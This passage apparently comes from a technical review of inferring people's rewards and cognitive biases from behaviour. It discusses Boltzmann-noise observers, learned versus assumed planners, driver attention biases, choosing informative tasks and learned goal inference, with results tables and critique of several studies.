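Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann noise with β = 10, whatever bias the agent had. The resulting errors were much larger than the differences in error between one correctly modelled bias and another. In some cases, the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

In one example, an agent that plans only a few steps ahead heads for a small nearby reward because it never considers the larger one further away. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. This agent's most likely action is not optimal, so it fails the second condition in Skalse and Abate's theorem.

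An observer can be usually right and still score worse than the prior, because the measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. Keeping an even prior over 64 reward functions gives the true one a probability of 1.6%, for a penalty of 4.2. Each time an observer gives the true reward function a probability of one in a billion, the penalty is 20.7. A lower β would probably have made the errors less confident. But a robot that acts only when it is sure does harm through its confident mistakes.

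An observer with an imperfect model of the bias could still improve on the Boltzmann assumption. Knowing the kind of bias was often enough, even without knowing its strength. An observer who modelled a short planning horizon as steep discounting, or the reverse, also did better than one who assumed Boltzmann noise. But only an observer with a precise model of the bias can use the extra information in irrational behaviour.

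### Learning the planner from behaviour

An observer who doesn't know the agent's bias might try to learn it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem rules this out if the observer assumes nothing about the planner. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The person's behavior could still be explained by the opposite rewards and a planner that minimizes them, so they tried adding a further assumption. In one version of their method, they supplied the person's rewards for some tasks, and in the other, they assumed that the person is close to optimal.

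Both versions use a neural network that predicts the person's moves from a maze and its rewards. In the known-rewards version, the researchers trained the network on 7,000 mazes, then kept it fixed and adjusted the rewards in 1,000 new mazes until its predictions matched the person's moves. In the near-optimal version, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together on 8,000 mazes.

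The experiments used six simulated planners, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table shows the reward a helper would collect by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum available. The naive planner gives in to temptation, and the overconfident one underestimates the risk that a move will go wrong. All the columns except the last use the neural network.

| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, near-optimal start | Exact planner |
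|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Optimal with noise | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But Shah and colleagues (2019) concluded that the benefit was small compared with the accuracy lost by using a neural network instead of an exact planner. That conclusion holds for the six people who acted without noise. The exact planner did best for them, even though it had the wrong model of the biased ones. For five of the six noisy people, the exact planner did worse than learning the planner with some known rewards, often by a wide margin. The study didn't test an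 exact planner with the right amount of noise, which would have been a fairer comparison.

When the network and the rewards were learned together from scratch, without the near-optimal start, a helper using the inferred rewards collected only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted an optimal person's moves in mazes with new walls better, getting 72.4% right compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-optimal start. The helper's score was 2.6% for all 12 simulated people, which suggests that the inferred rewards didn't depend on the behaviour at all and that the network alone accounted for it. Such a network is the planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, which produces the right behaviour whatever the rewards are.

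Newer networks may plan more accurately than those from 2019, but an assumption about the planner or the rewards would still be necessary, because the theorem applies to any method of learning.

### Estimating a bias when the rewards are known

Banerjee and colleagues, whose simulated drivers overlooked cones, ice and parked cars, avoid the problem by assuming that the observer already knows the driver's rewards. This is reasonable for driving, where nearly everyone wants to arrive without crashing. The observer also knows how the road affects the car and which biases are possible, and assumes that the driver attends to the same objects throughout a drive. The observer infers only the strength of each bias.

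In the model, the driver first chooses which objects to notice. The driver scores each possible set by how well a plan based on those objects would turn out, minus 1 for each object, plus or minus an adjustment for the driver's biases. The driver picks a set using a softmax over these scores, then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The observer calculates the probability of a drive by averaging over the sets the driver might have noticed.

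To test whether ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could work without this model, they simulated 100 drives by someone who tended to ignore ice. The ordinary method was given the true rewards for reaching the goal and hitting things, and it could adjust the noise and the discount rate and add a reward for driving on ice. Its best imitation was more erratic than the simulated driver and sometimes never reached the goal. It also mostly avoided one of two ice patches that the driver had crossed about equally often.

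A more flexible reward function would have fitted better. Skalse and Abate note that if the observer assumes softmax choices, every policy that gives each action a positive probability has a reward function that reproduces it. But under such a reward function, driving on ice would count as something the driver wanted, so a helper might steer towards the ice.

The method also worked on ten traffic scenes from a dataset of real roads. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers who each noticed only one other vehicle in a scene, and recovered each driver's biases from about 12 minutes of driving. They haven't yet tested the method on human drivers, who might notice a hazard halfway through a drive.

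### Choosing a task that exposes the limitation

The tendency to overlook parked cars was hard to estimate because it rarely changed what the drivers did. An observer who can choose the task can look for one where the limitation affects behavior. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) does this by choosing the task expected to reduce the observer's uncertainty the most.

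The simulated agents play a game on a branching tree. An agent can give up 1 point to uncover the reward at any branching point, and then picks a path from the root to the end of a branch. The observer infers how many steps ahead the agent plans (1, 2 or 3) and, in some tests, whether it remembers the last two or the last five rewards it uncovered. The observer already knows the possible rewards, the one-point penalty for uncovering one, the form of the agent's planner and the way the agent forgets.

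Deeper trees made the agents' planning horizons easier to infer. In a tree two levels deep, agents with different horizons behaved identically, so the observer gave the true horizon a probability of 33%, no better than guessing. The probability rose to 50% with three levels, 62% with five and 64% with six. When the observer had to infer memory as well, the probability it gave to the true combination of horizon and memory rose from 17% with two levels to 78% with five.

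Dubey and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how informative each tree would be without repeating all the simulations. In the test with memory, ranking the trees by size gave the same order. The network might be more useful for tasks that differ in more than size. Larger trees require more work from the player, and trees with three or four levels gave more information per click.

The paper reports that, on the two-level tree, the observer perfectly identified one kind of agent, the one that planned one step ahead and remembered two rewards. This is probably an artefact, because the observer was right about one combination in six overall on that tree, exactly what it would score by always giving the same answer.

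### Goal inference without a coded planner

A neural network can also learn to infer goals from examples, without anyone writing a planner. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) trained one on 2,040 simulated walks by 15 people around a map with 24 possible destinations. The network uses a person's earlier walks to estimate which places they like and which they believe are closed, then combines these estimates with the current walk to predict the destination.

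The network needs no rule about efficient routes, but its training data still contains the assumption, because the simulated people take nearly the shortest path to their goal, with some noise. Training also uses each person's true preferences, beliefs and goals, which nobody could supply for real pedestrians, and a fixed list of destinations.

Doering and colleagues compared the network with an inverse planner that used a Boltzmann rule for each step and the person's past visits as a prior. The table shows how often each ranked the true destination first.

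| Share of the walk seen | Learned network | Boltzmann inverse planner |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 36.3% | 34.8% |
| 60% | 40.6% | 38.1% |
| 100% | 55.6% | 93.1% |

The first three differences are small for a test with 480 walks, so neither method was clearly better partway through. The large gap at the end is weak evidence about inferring goals early, because by then the person has arrived. The network averages information from the whole walk, so the final position has little influence on its answer. The planner also had an advantage throughout, because its rule closely matched the way the simulator generated the walks.

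Because the network estimates beliefs separately, the researchers could edit them to see how its prediction changed. Halfway through a walk, they changed the estimate so that the person believed their true destination was closed. In the simulator, nobody sets out for a place they believe is closed, so the predicted probability of that destination should have dropped to zero. It fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for familiar people and 2.4 for new ones. The network had learned to predict a destination from the direction of a walk, but had barely learned that people don't walk to places they think are closed.
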